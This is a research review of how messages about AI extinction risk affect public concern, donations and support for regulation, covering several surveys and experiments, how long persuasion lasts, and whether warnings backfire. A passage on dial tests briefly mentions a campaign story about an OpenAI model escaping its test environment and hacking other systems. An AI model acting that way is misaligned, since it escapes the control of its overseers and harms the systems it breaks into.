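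The US government made those decisions, and it has an aid budget and officials responsible for disasters. Philip Brown and Jessica Minty's *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving after the 2004 Tsunami* (2008) looks at private giving. It estimates that each extra minute of coverage on the evening news raised online donations to a typical relief agency by about 13% of its daily average. Their evidence is weaker, because coverage and generosity may both have risen on days when the news from the region was worse. Still, the two studies make it likely that coverage affects giving as well as opinion.

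The effect is probably smaller for AI risk. Television viewers could see the tsunami's victims, nobody disputed that it had happened, and relief agencies could say what a donation would buy. A warning about superintelligence concerns people who haven't yet been harmed, and experts disagree about whether they will be. Someone who accepts the warning must still decide whether research, campaigning or a political donation would help.

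Psychologists have often argued that people give more to help one identifiable person than to help people described only by statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who read figures about hunger gave $1.14. However, a 2016 review that combined many such experiments found only a small effect, and a larger repeat of the Rokia study in 2023 found none. The lack of a visible victim may therefore matter less to donations for AI risk work than disagreement about the danger and what money can do about it.

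AI has visible victims, such as the children at the centre of lawsuits against chatbot companies. A campaign could use their stories to raise money, but donors moved by those stories might reasonably choose to give to a child-protection charity rather than to research on superintelligence.

Climate change is a closer comparison, because it was also a contested danger that lay largely in the future. Purchases of carbon offsets rose in places where cinemas had shown *An Inconvenient Truth*. But offsets were simple to buy, with a price per tonne of carbon, whereas AI safety groups can't offer a price per unit of risk removed. Their largest donors also usually spend months talking to researchers and advisers before giving.

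## Do messages about AI risk change what people believe and support?

People who will never work on AI safety or donate to it can still support a law. Public opinion is also easier to study than careers or donations, because researchers can show people a message and ask what they think a few minutes later. Most such studies find that warnings about AI make people more worried, at least briefly, though the size of the change depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

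### Short arguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of the American public by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave the estimate again.

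In the largest poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change given that estimates averaged 24%. The arguments may not have caused this rise. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a gap as large as the one between 20% and 15% would still appear about one time in 17.

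One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts presented it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, although the claim was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked ninth at raising their estimates. People's ratings of an argument are therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their minds.

In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments. AI Impacts didn't randomly assign people to the two versions, and 40 is a small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce a three-to-one split among the 28 who changed their estimates. Debates and documentaries that include sceptics might have the same effect. One reader suggested answering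 each counterargument, which might cancel its effect.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. Those using a slider changed their estimates more often, both up and down, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Those choosing from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates of the risk, although campaigners rely on it heavily, as in the Center for AI Safety's statement. The text mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and one reader suggested that this number pulled higher estimates down. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about AI as a rival species. But only about 45 people read each argument in the largest poll, so a repeat could easily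 produce a different order.

### Articles, videos and stories

Alexia Georgiadis found a bigger change when she tested news articles and videos for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity. She ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. On average, people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at 13.5% before seeing the material and 20.3% afterwards. That rise of 6.8 points is about five times the one AI Impacts found. Full articles and videos may persuade people better than a short argument.

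Georgiadis's study had no control group, however. Her participants answered a question about extinction from AI, watched or read something on the subject, and answered the question again. Many could have guessed how she expected their answers to change, and some may have changed them to match.

She also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause human extinction, and counted those who moved AI up the list or added it. The share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. This measure counts every rise and ignores falls, so random changes in people's answers would look like an effect. In AI Impacts' largest poll, it would count the fifth of people who became more concerned after the arguments and leave out the 15% who became less concerned.

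Videos raised the extinction estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the videos and articles also differed in content, length and speakers, so the format may not explain the difference. One reader thought a CNN clip did especially well because Stephen Hawking appeared in it, while another credited James Barrat, who spoke in the same clip. Georgiadis recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Another reader warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the public.

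Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also used Prolific for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data fit a change that many times better than no change.

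The result was inconclusive for the belief that humans might lose control of AI, a central claim of most AI risk campaigns. A warning may worsen people's opinion of AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger it describes.

The questions about safety testing and loss of control also changed between the first survey and the second to avoid repetition. If the later questions were easier to agree with, answers would shift even if nobody had changed their mind. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because both surveys asked the same question.

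The other 718 people in the study read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI systems as if they were people who think and decide, and others avoided such language. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, so what creators say about AI probably matters more than whether they describe it in human terms.

Stories about individual people may raise concern about AI more than statistics do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about a harm such as a deepfake or a dangerous chatbot. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. Concern about AI rose after every story, but it rose more after the versions that followed a victim,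 which readers found more vivid.

The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, and it was the only one set in the future. This suggests that a story can use an identifiable victim even for a danger that hasn't happened yet. The result is about worry, and there is weaker evidence that describing a single victim raises donations. One reader of Ward's results cautioned that raising concern is only worthwhile if people also learn something true.

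### What a control group would have changed

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports much stronger results from a pilot study of 100 Americans. Each person read one of four short texts about AI risk and answered questions, which took about three minutes in total. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public concern is very easy to influence.

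Wilson asked people once, after the reading, whether it had affected their concern, but didn't ask how concerned they had been beforehand. They could answer that they were less concerned, unchanged, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned. Three of the five answers counted as an increase, so people answering at random would have produced a figure of 60%. Participants may also have found it awkward to say the text had no effect, especially the 20 who were Wilson's friends and family.

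In the AI Impacts poll, where people gave an estimate before and after reading, only 20% raised their estimate. The texts and questions were different, but much of the gap between 20% and 79% is probably because the 79% figure comes from people judging their own change of mind.

Wilson had no control group. If 20% of people who read an unrelated article had also said they were more concerned, the texts would have raised the figure by 59 points instead of 79. Without that group, he could only compare the four texts with one another. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but with 25 readers per text, differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

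Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked audience members the same questions before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then discussed the subject with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys.

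After Soares spoke, attendees' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was 70%, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. Most of that reflects who chose to attend, since the median was already 50% beforehand. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question, though without the assumption about companies.

Attendees' views on policy were just as unusual. Before the event, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with about 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the event the figure was 96%, which is little evidence that Soares convinced people, because almost all of them had agreed beforehand.

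The rise in the median from 50% to 70% also makes the event look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range as its value, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, and those who knew least about the subject shifted their answers the most.

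| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers plausibly changed their minds more because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and people surprised by the talk may have decided they hadn't known much before. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

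Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the six-point rise came from the arguments. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and the unconvinced may have been more likely to leave early. The organisers could have dealt with both problems by holding a lottery for seats and sending the second survey to everyone who entered, including those who didn't win a seat.

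A lottery for seats would create a control group and show how much the event affected people who wanted to hear Soares speak. Those people wouldn't be representative of the public, though, because most of the public wouldn't go to a talk with that title.

Estimates rose despite Kestin's counterarguments, whereas the counterarguments in the AI Impacts poll seem to have lowered them. Two possible reasons are that Soares could reply and that his audience already took the danger seriously.

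### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Worry about AI helps a campaign only if people then support doing something about it. The best evidence comes from an experiment by a master's student at Oxford, who randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One article concentrated on the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

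The frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% called the risk of extinction from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's.

All three articles also increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People found the hopeful article more credible, and it made them more confident that regulation would work. People who felt afraid also tended to support regulation more, so hope itself may not have persuaded readers. They may need to believe both that the danger is real and that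 a law would reduce it.

The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Campaigners for a pause might therefore have more reason to use frightening messages than campaigners for a regulator.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the Harvard survey or Wilson's pilot, but the student wrote only one article for each tone. Another frightening article might have done better or worse. The student also tested many outcomes without firm predictions and advised readers to treat the findings with caution.

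Many Americans would support these policies without reading a message first. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) estimated that 51% of American adults would back a temporary pause on AI research, and supporters outnumbered opponents under several wordings of the question. If half the public already agrees, a campaign may gain more by getting supporters to act than by winning new ones.

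Favourable messages about AI can also reduce support for regulation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. In ordinary life, the same person may see a warning from campaigners and an advertisement from an AI company on the same day, so experiments that show a warning on its own could overstate its effect.

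### Extinction or everyday harms?

Some campaigners think talking about extinction is the wrong way to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting with jobs and children instead. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, and extinction had already ranked last in its polling.

In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

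The meaning of "best" here depends on the method, which market researchers call maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random from the 18, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The purpose was to find the messages most likely to make people do something such as sign a petition. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

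If 1,000 people see a message, and 350 pick it as the most compelling of the four in its set and 150 as the least, it scores 0.2. People pick one "most" and one "least" from every set, so the scores of all the messages average zero. There would be a top three and a bottom three whether all eighteen messages were brilliant or useless.

The test therefore shows that people preferred the messages about jobs to the ones about extinction. It had no control group, so it doesn't show whether either set of messages changed anyone's opinion, and participants had no chance to sign a petition. AI Impacts' experience with the argument about music suggests that people can find a message compelling without changing their minds.

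People may also prefer messages that they already agree with. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about what AI will do to the job market, so they would learn little from a warning about jobs. Such a warning could still prompt them to act, but Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people rarely connected worries about their own jobs with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

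Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence can change a theme's rank. Mental health scored poorly mainly because people disliked a line saying that AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero. Messages about extinction might also have scored higher with better wording, but the theme ranked low in most groups, which suggests that wording wasn't the only problem.

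Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the result. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and they engage more with subjects that touch their own lives. Researchers have found these tendencies in other areas, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for them with AI. A survey by Clearer Thinking counts somewhat against the third reason, because its respondents were more concerned about AI's effect on society than on themselves.

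A British experiment provides better evidence that extinction is a weak theme for getting people to act. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described the experiment's design in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. It planned to divide participants into groups, have each group read about a different harm, and measure both what participants said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

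The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act. Job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure combines the groups, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign.

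The index may also exaggerate the differences. If the researchers gave the most effective message a score of 100 and measured the others against it, a score of 14 means the message about extinction had about a seventh of the effect of the one about environmental harms. The gap in people's behaviour could be large or small, depending on how much the environmental message achieved.

Extinction messages ranked last in both studies, which makes it more likely that they really are weak. The results differ more on which theme works best. Jobs ranked first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but scored far below the environment in the British one. A campaign that chose its theme from the American results might miss one that works much better.

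The essay also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, and people in the town were opposing one building that they could hope to stop.

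A campaign can raise different subjects with different audiences. The essay accepts that ControlAI has won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians by warning about catastrophe, and objects only to using extinction to build mass pressure. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also suggest that warnings about extinction don't make people less concerned about immediate harms.

### Would support won on jobs extend to loss of control?

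Even if messages about jobs or children get more people to act, they help prevent a catastrophe only if the resulting laws also apply to dangerous AI. Trippenbach and colleagues think this could happen. After a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, politicians might require companies to test AI systems before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability for harm. The officials who enforce these rules could later apply them to more dangerous systems.

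The essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of Molly Russell, who had seen harmful content on Instagram, was at first a story about children and social media. The law that followed gave a regulator broad powers over online platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

But people who worry about jobs can get what they want from laws that do nothing about loss of control. Retraining, higher unemployment benefits or limits on replacing staff would all help workers without stopping any company from building superintelligence. Parents may be satisfied once chatbots check users' ages. Residents who oppose a local data centre can get what they want even if the company builds it in the next county. The Online Safety Act grew a great deal, but it still mainly aims to protect people from what they encounter online.

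Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans, and say that campaigners would have to keep linking each harm to broader rules. One campaigner had hoped that people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually accept the argument about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year at PauseAI, the campaigner concluded that this strategy was not a good idea.

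The answer depends partly on which policy a campaign wants. Mandatory testing and audits could protect teenagers from harmful chatbots and the world from much more capable systems, so the Center for Humane Technology could plausibly win support for them by talking about either danger. But someone who fears losing their job to ordinary office software has no particular reason to support the international halt that MIRI wants.

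One way around the problem is to begin with everyday harms and then move on to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this after testing messages on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The most effective story started with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and ended with future catastrophes.

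Dial tests measure reactions to a message but don't compare the audience's later opinions with those of people who never heard it. They can't show whether listeners persuaded by the opening about jobs also supported rules against loss of control by the end. The Oxford experiment is more direct evidence on that point, because its articles were about catastrophe from the start and still raised support for both a pause and a regulator.

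## How long does persuasion last?

The Oxford student measured support for regulation shortly after people read about AI catastrophe. Laws take months or years to pass, and career changes can take as long. A message whose effect disappears in a week helps a campaign only if people act within that week.

### Measuring what remains

Persistence is the share of a message's first effect that remains when researchers ask the same people again:

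persistence = later effect ÷ first effect

Each effect is the difference between people who saw the message and a control group at the same time. Suppose 40% of people who have just watched a video support a pause on AI development, compared with 30% of the control group. The first effect is 10 percentage points. A month later, 36% of the viewers and 32% of the control group support a pause, so the effect is four points and persistence is 40%. A researcher without a control group might compare the 36% with the 30% of viewers who supported a pause before the video, and conclude that 60% of the effect had lasted. That would overstate persistence, because part of the six-point rise came from something else, such as the news.

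People who drop out between surveys can also distort the figure. Suppose a video persuades 200 of its 1,000 viewers to support a law that nobody in the control group supports, and 100 of them still support it a month later, so half the effect has lasted. But suppose all 100 answer the second survey because they still care about the subject, while only half of the other 900 viewers do. The researcher finds 100 supporters among 550 respondents, or 18.2%, compared with 20% in the first survey, and concludes that 91% of the effect has lasted.

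Researchers can check whether equal shares of the two groups return for the follow-up, and can recalculate the first effect using only the people who returned. These checks help but aren't perfect, since different kinds of people may drop out of each group even if the numbers are equal. Persistence is also hard to measure when the first effect is small. AI Impacts' short arguments raised estimates of the risk by only about 1.3 points, so a follow-up would have needed a very large sample to show whether half of that remained.

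### From one week to ten months

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let political scientists randomise the start date and volume of its television advertising in 18 of the state's media markets. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, tracked the results with about 1,000 telephone interviews a day. Enough advertising for the average person to see about ten advertisements in a week raised Perry's vote share by 4.73 percentage points that week. A week later, the effect was effectively zero (−0.17 points).

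J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by a research centre that promotes randomised trials, puts the cost of the heaviest advertising at about $3 million a week. That was a low price, less than $5 for each voter persuaded, but the voters did not stay persuaded until the primary election in March.

Seth Hill and three colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2000 presidential election. According to early figures quoted by Washington Monthly (2012), 50% to 75% of the effect of advertisements disappeared within a week and almost all of it within two. In the final version of their study, however, some of the effect lasted at least six weeks.

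The effects of newspaper opinion pieces lasted much longer. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 Americans through a website for paid online tasks. Each person read either nothing or one of five published articles making a libertarian argument, such as the case for a flat tax. Straight afterwards, about 70% of readers agreed with the author, on a scale set so that half the control group agreed. About half of this effect remained after 10 days, and almost as much remained after 30. By then 69% of participants were still answering, and reading an article had no detectable effect on whether they did.

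The articles also shifted opinion among 2,181 journalists, congressional staff and other professionals, though by 12 points instead of 20. Coppock and colleagues estimate that an opinion piece costs between 50 cents and $3 per mind changed. That estimate uses the immediate effect, and counting only the minds still changed a month later would about double the cost. Two of the researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that paid the participants and whose employees wrote most of the articles, but Cato had agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

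Face-to-face conversations can have effects that last for months. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) ran an experiment with 56 canvassers and 501 voters in South Florida. The canvassers spent about ten minutes asking voters to think about a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to the experience of transgender people. Voters in the control group talked about recycling. Prejudice fell, and the effect was still there three months later. This experiment is more reliable than an earlier paper that made a similar claim about canvassing, which *Science* retracted after Broockman and Kalla helped to uncover fraud (The Monkey Cage, *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people*, 2016).

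In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later study, measured persuasion after a much longer delay. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI had originally shifted these participants' opinions by 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that shift remained. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero.

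In the same study, people who had talked with an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

| Message | Time since message | Share of first effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements in Texas | 1 week | None |
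| Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 to 30 days | About 50% |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Doorstep conversation about prejudice | 3 months | Effect still present |
| Conversation with AI (2026 study) | About 10 months | 14% |
| Text conversation with a person (2026 study) | About 10 months | 5%, possibly none |

The last two percentages are too uncertain to show that AI's effects fade more slowly than people's. AI's remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect.

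Persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it faded at a steady rate, with 40% of the effect surviving each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% in the 2026 study. The opinion pieces lost half their effect in ten days and almost none of the rest in the next twenty. A survey a few days after a message may therefore measure an effect that is still falling quickly, and a survey a month later gives a better idea of what will last.

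### Why some effects last longer

Psychologists generally expect opinions to last longer when people have thought through an argument. Perry's main advertisement showed sweeping landscapes while he said he was proud of Texas, which gave viewers little to think about. The opinion pieces took two to four minutes to read and contained facts and reasons. Coppock and colleagues suggest that their immediate effect came partly from priming (bringing a consideration to the front of someone's mind), which wore off within days, and partly from information, which people kept. Gerber and colleagues think priming best explains what happened in Texas.

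The 2026 AI study fits this theory less well. The AI models replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. People talking with AI probably had less chance to think of objections, so its effect should have faded faster. Instead, AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did.

Repetition might also make persuasion last, but the Texas result shows that repeating a short advertisement isn't enough. Better evidence for repetition comes from Merseyside, where many people stopped buying The Sun after its coverage of the 1989 Hillsborough football disaster. *Tabloid media campaigns and public opinion* compares attitudes there with those in other northern English counties over 30 years. The Sun campaigned against the European Union, and people in Merseyside became more favourable to the EU than they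 would otherwise have been. This suggests that steady coverage can shape opinion, though few people will watch AI risk videos as regularly as people once read a daily newspaper.

How much people already know about a subject may affect both how much a message changes their views and how long the change lasts. Hill and his colleagues found that advertisements had larger immediate effects in state and congressional elections than in presidential ones, but that these effects faded faster. Voters usually know less about the candidates in smaller races, so one advertisement can easily change their views and the next can easily change them again. People new to AI risk may respond similarly. Newcomers at the Harvard event changed their estimates most, but nobody knows whether they later changed them back.

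Opposing messages could also erase an effect, but they don't always. After Broockman and Kalla showed voters arguments against a law protecting transgender people from discrimination, those who had had the doorstep conversation still supported the law more than the control group did. But the voters encountered those arguments in a study, whereas an AI company with a large advertising budget could repeat its case for months.

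No study in the table varied depth of thought, repetition, prior knowledge and opposition one at a time. The studies also measured different things, from voting intentions to prejudice, and some opinions may be more stable than others, since a voter can switch candidates without changing any deeper belief.

### *An Inconvenient Truth*

The closest precedent for a film about AI risk is *An Inconvenient Truth*, a 2006 documentary in which the former US vice president Al Gore lectures on climate change. It was the fourth highest-grossing documentary when economists studied it a few years later. Gore spends most of the film arguing that climate change is real and dangerous. He ends with a general appeal to act, and the only specific suggestions, such as driving less and changing a light bulb, appear during the credits.

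Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied cinema audiences and students. After watching *An Inconvenient Truth*, people knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned about the environment and were more willing to reduce their emissions. A month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily led to action. The Conversation's *Ten years on* describes the result as little change in behaviour.

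Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, studied the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* using purchase records instead of people's own reports of what they had done. He obtained records of 12,902 carbon offsets sold by Carbonfund, a nonprofit that takes payments to cancel out customers' emissions, and a list of the 1,389 American postcodes where cinemas showed the film. He compared areas within ten miles of one of these postcodes with areas further away. In June and July 2006, purchases rose about 50% more in the nearby areas. The two groups followed similar trends before the film's release and after it left cinemas, so the film probably caused the increase.

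By October the difference was close to zero, but viewers may not have lost interest. Few people were still watching the film in cinemas, and someone who had bought a year's offset in June didn't need another. The summer of 2007, when the first offsets ran out, was a better test. Jacobsen found no second increase then, so most people who had bought an offset because of the film apparently didn't renew. He could have missed a modest number of renewals, though, because the film had led to only about 182 extra purchases from Carbonfund. If a third of those customers had renewed, their 60 or so purchases would have been hard to detect among well over 500. Carbonfund also didn't remind customers that a year had passed.

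Those 182 offsets were worth about $16,000. Jacobsen roughly estimates that the film led to 7,280 extra purchases from all sellers nationally, enough to offset a year's emissions from 5,500 homes. At typical ticket prices, about three million people saw the film in those two months, so roughly one viewer in 400 bought an offset because of it. This is a good conversion rate for a purchase that often cost about $100, but the offsets did very little to reduce climate change.

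The film could have mattered more through public opinion. The share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the earth rose from 41% to 50% between June and July 2006, according to Pew Research Center polls that Jacobsen cites. He thinks the film plausibly caused some of the rise. Gallup's *Did Hollywood's Glare Heat Up Public Concern About Global Warming* (2007) reports a smaller increase in its measure of concern, from 36% to 41% in the year to March 2007. Neither poll can separate the film's effect from that of other climate news, and national averages can hide a growing gap between the parties.

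A later climate film, *The Age of Stupid*, shows a man in 2055 looking back from a ruined world. Its stated aim was to turn 250 million viewers into activists. Howell (2011), in *Lights, camera … action*, surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after they saw it. They left more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something, but these effects had disappeared when 162 of them answered another survey 10 to 14 weeks later. Howell (2014), in *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications*, followed 104 of the viewers until June 2010 and found no lasting rise in concern or motivation.

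Before the film, 82% of viewers were already very concerned about climate change and 62% had given money to a group that campaigned on it, so their concern had little room to rise. The study also had no control group. Some viewers reported changing their behaviour, even though their attitudes had returned to where they started. If the film did cause these changes, a brief increase in motivation can be useful when people act on it immediately. But Howell came to doubt how reliably people could say which of their actions were due to the film.

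### One video or the first of many?

No published study seems to have measured how long the effect of a message about AI risk lasts. AI Impacts, Kestin and Soares, and the Oxford student all measured only initial effects, and campaigners shouldn't assume these will last.

Studies of persuasion on other subjects give a rough idea of how long the effect might last. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, news articles and videos raised people's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 6.8 percentage points. If that rise was real and faded like the effect of the opinion pieces, half of it, or 3.4 points, would remain after a month. If it faded like the effect of conversations with AI, 14% of it, or about one point, would remain after ten months.

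These calculations assume that one viewing has an immediate effect that then fades. If that is right, campaigners should release a video just before a vote or a course deadline and ask viewers to act at once, as Siliconversations did when it asked viewers to email legislators.

Trazzi and others who make AI risk videos tend to think of one viewing as the first of many. Suppose each video raises concern by E points and a share r of any effect survives until the next one. After many videos, the total effect just after the latest is:

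E × (1 + r + r² + …) = E ÷ (1 − r)

If a monthly video adds five points and 40% of the effect survives each month, concern levels off at about 8.3 points above its starting level after each video and falls to 3.3 before the next. Regular viewing therefore maintains an effect that would otherwise almost disappear. The real total could be lower, because the tenth viewing of the same argument will probably add less than the first. It could be higher if each video explains something new, as Trazzi says happened when he encountered AI 2027 in several forms. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations with AI would sustain their effects or add to them.

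Average persistence also doesn't show how viewers differ. If 10% of the effect persists, every viewer may have kept a tenth of their new concern, or one in ten may have kept all of it. The average opinion would be the same, but only the second case is likely to produce researchers. People who stay interested look for more material on the subject, and YouTube tends to recommend videos similar to those they have watched. A survey a month after Ryan Kidd of MATS finished Yudkowsky's novel might have found no effect on his view of AI, but he now ranks it among his main influences.

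Kidd may be unusual, though, and for most viewers the impulse probably fades. The AI 2027 video gained roughly one subscriber for every 45 views. People can watch more videos without subscribing, but nothing suggests that most of the audience kept following the subject.

Researchers could test the argument for repeated exposure by randomly assigning people to watch either one AI risk video or several different ones over a few weeks. The argument would look weak if people who saw several were no more concerned six months later than people who saw one.

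It would also be weaker if the extra videos mostly reached people who were already convinced. Trazzi's impression is that the same people subscribe to all the AI safety channels. If he is right, a new channel may mostly reach people who already agree, while most people who saw AI 2027 once may never see another video on the subject.

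## Can warnings about AI backfire?

A message backfires if it leaves campaigners worse off than if they had said nothing. Critics of outreach about AI risk use the word for several claims, and the evidence is much better on some than on others. Some critics say that people who hear a warning become more sceptical, or that fear makes them deny the danger or give up. Others say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, or that publicity helps AI companies grow faster.

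### Do people harden against the message?

Backlash occurs when a message moves opinion in the opposite direction to the one intended. The best-known example comes from the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who showed people a correction to the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe the claim. Nyhan and Reifler called this the backfire effect.

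Other researchers have struggled to reproduce the backfire effect. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood first showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics, and only the one about Iraq's weapons backfired. The final paper, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), expanded the tests to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people. They deliberately included subjects that divide Americans, where backfire should be most likely, and found no correction that caused it.

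A warning about AI is usually an argument rather than a correction, so *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) is a closer comparison than studies of corrections. In three large experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, Guess and Coppock gave people evidence against their existing views. Opinion moved in the direction of the evidence in all three.

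The little evidence on AI fits this pattern. In the Oxford experiment on fear and hope, the frightening article made people less likely to call the risk of extinction "extremely low". If the article had backfired with many readers, that answer should have become more common.

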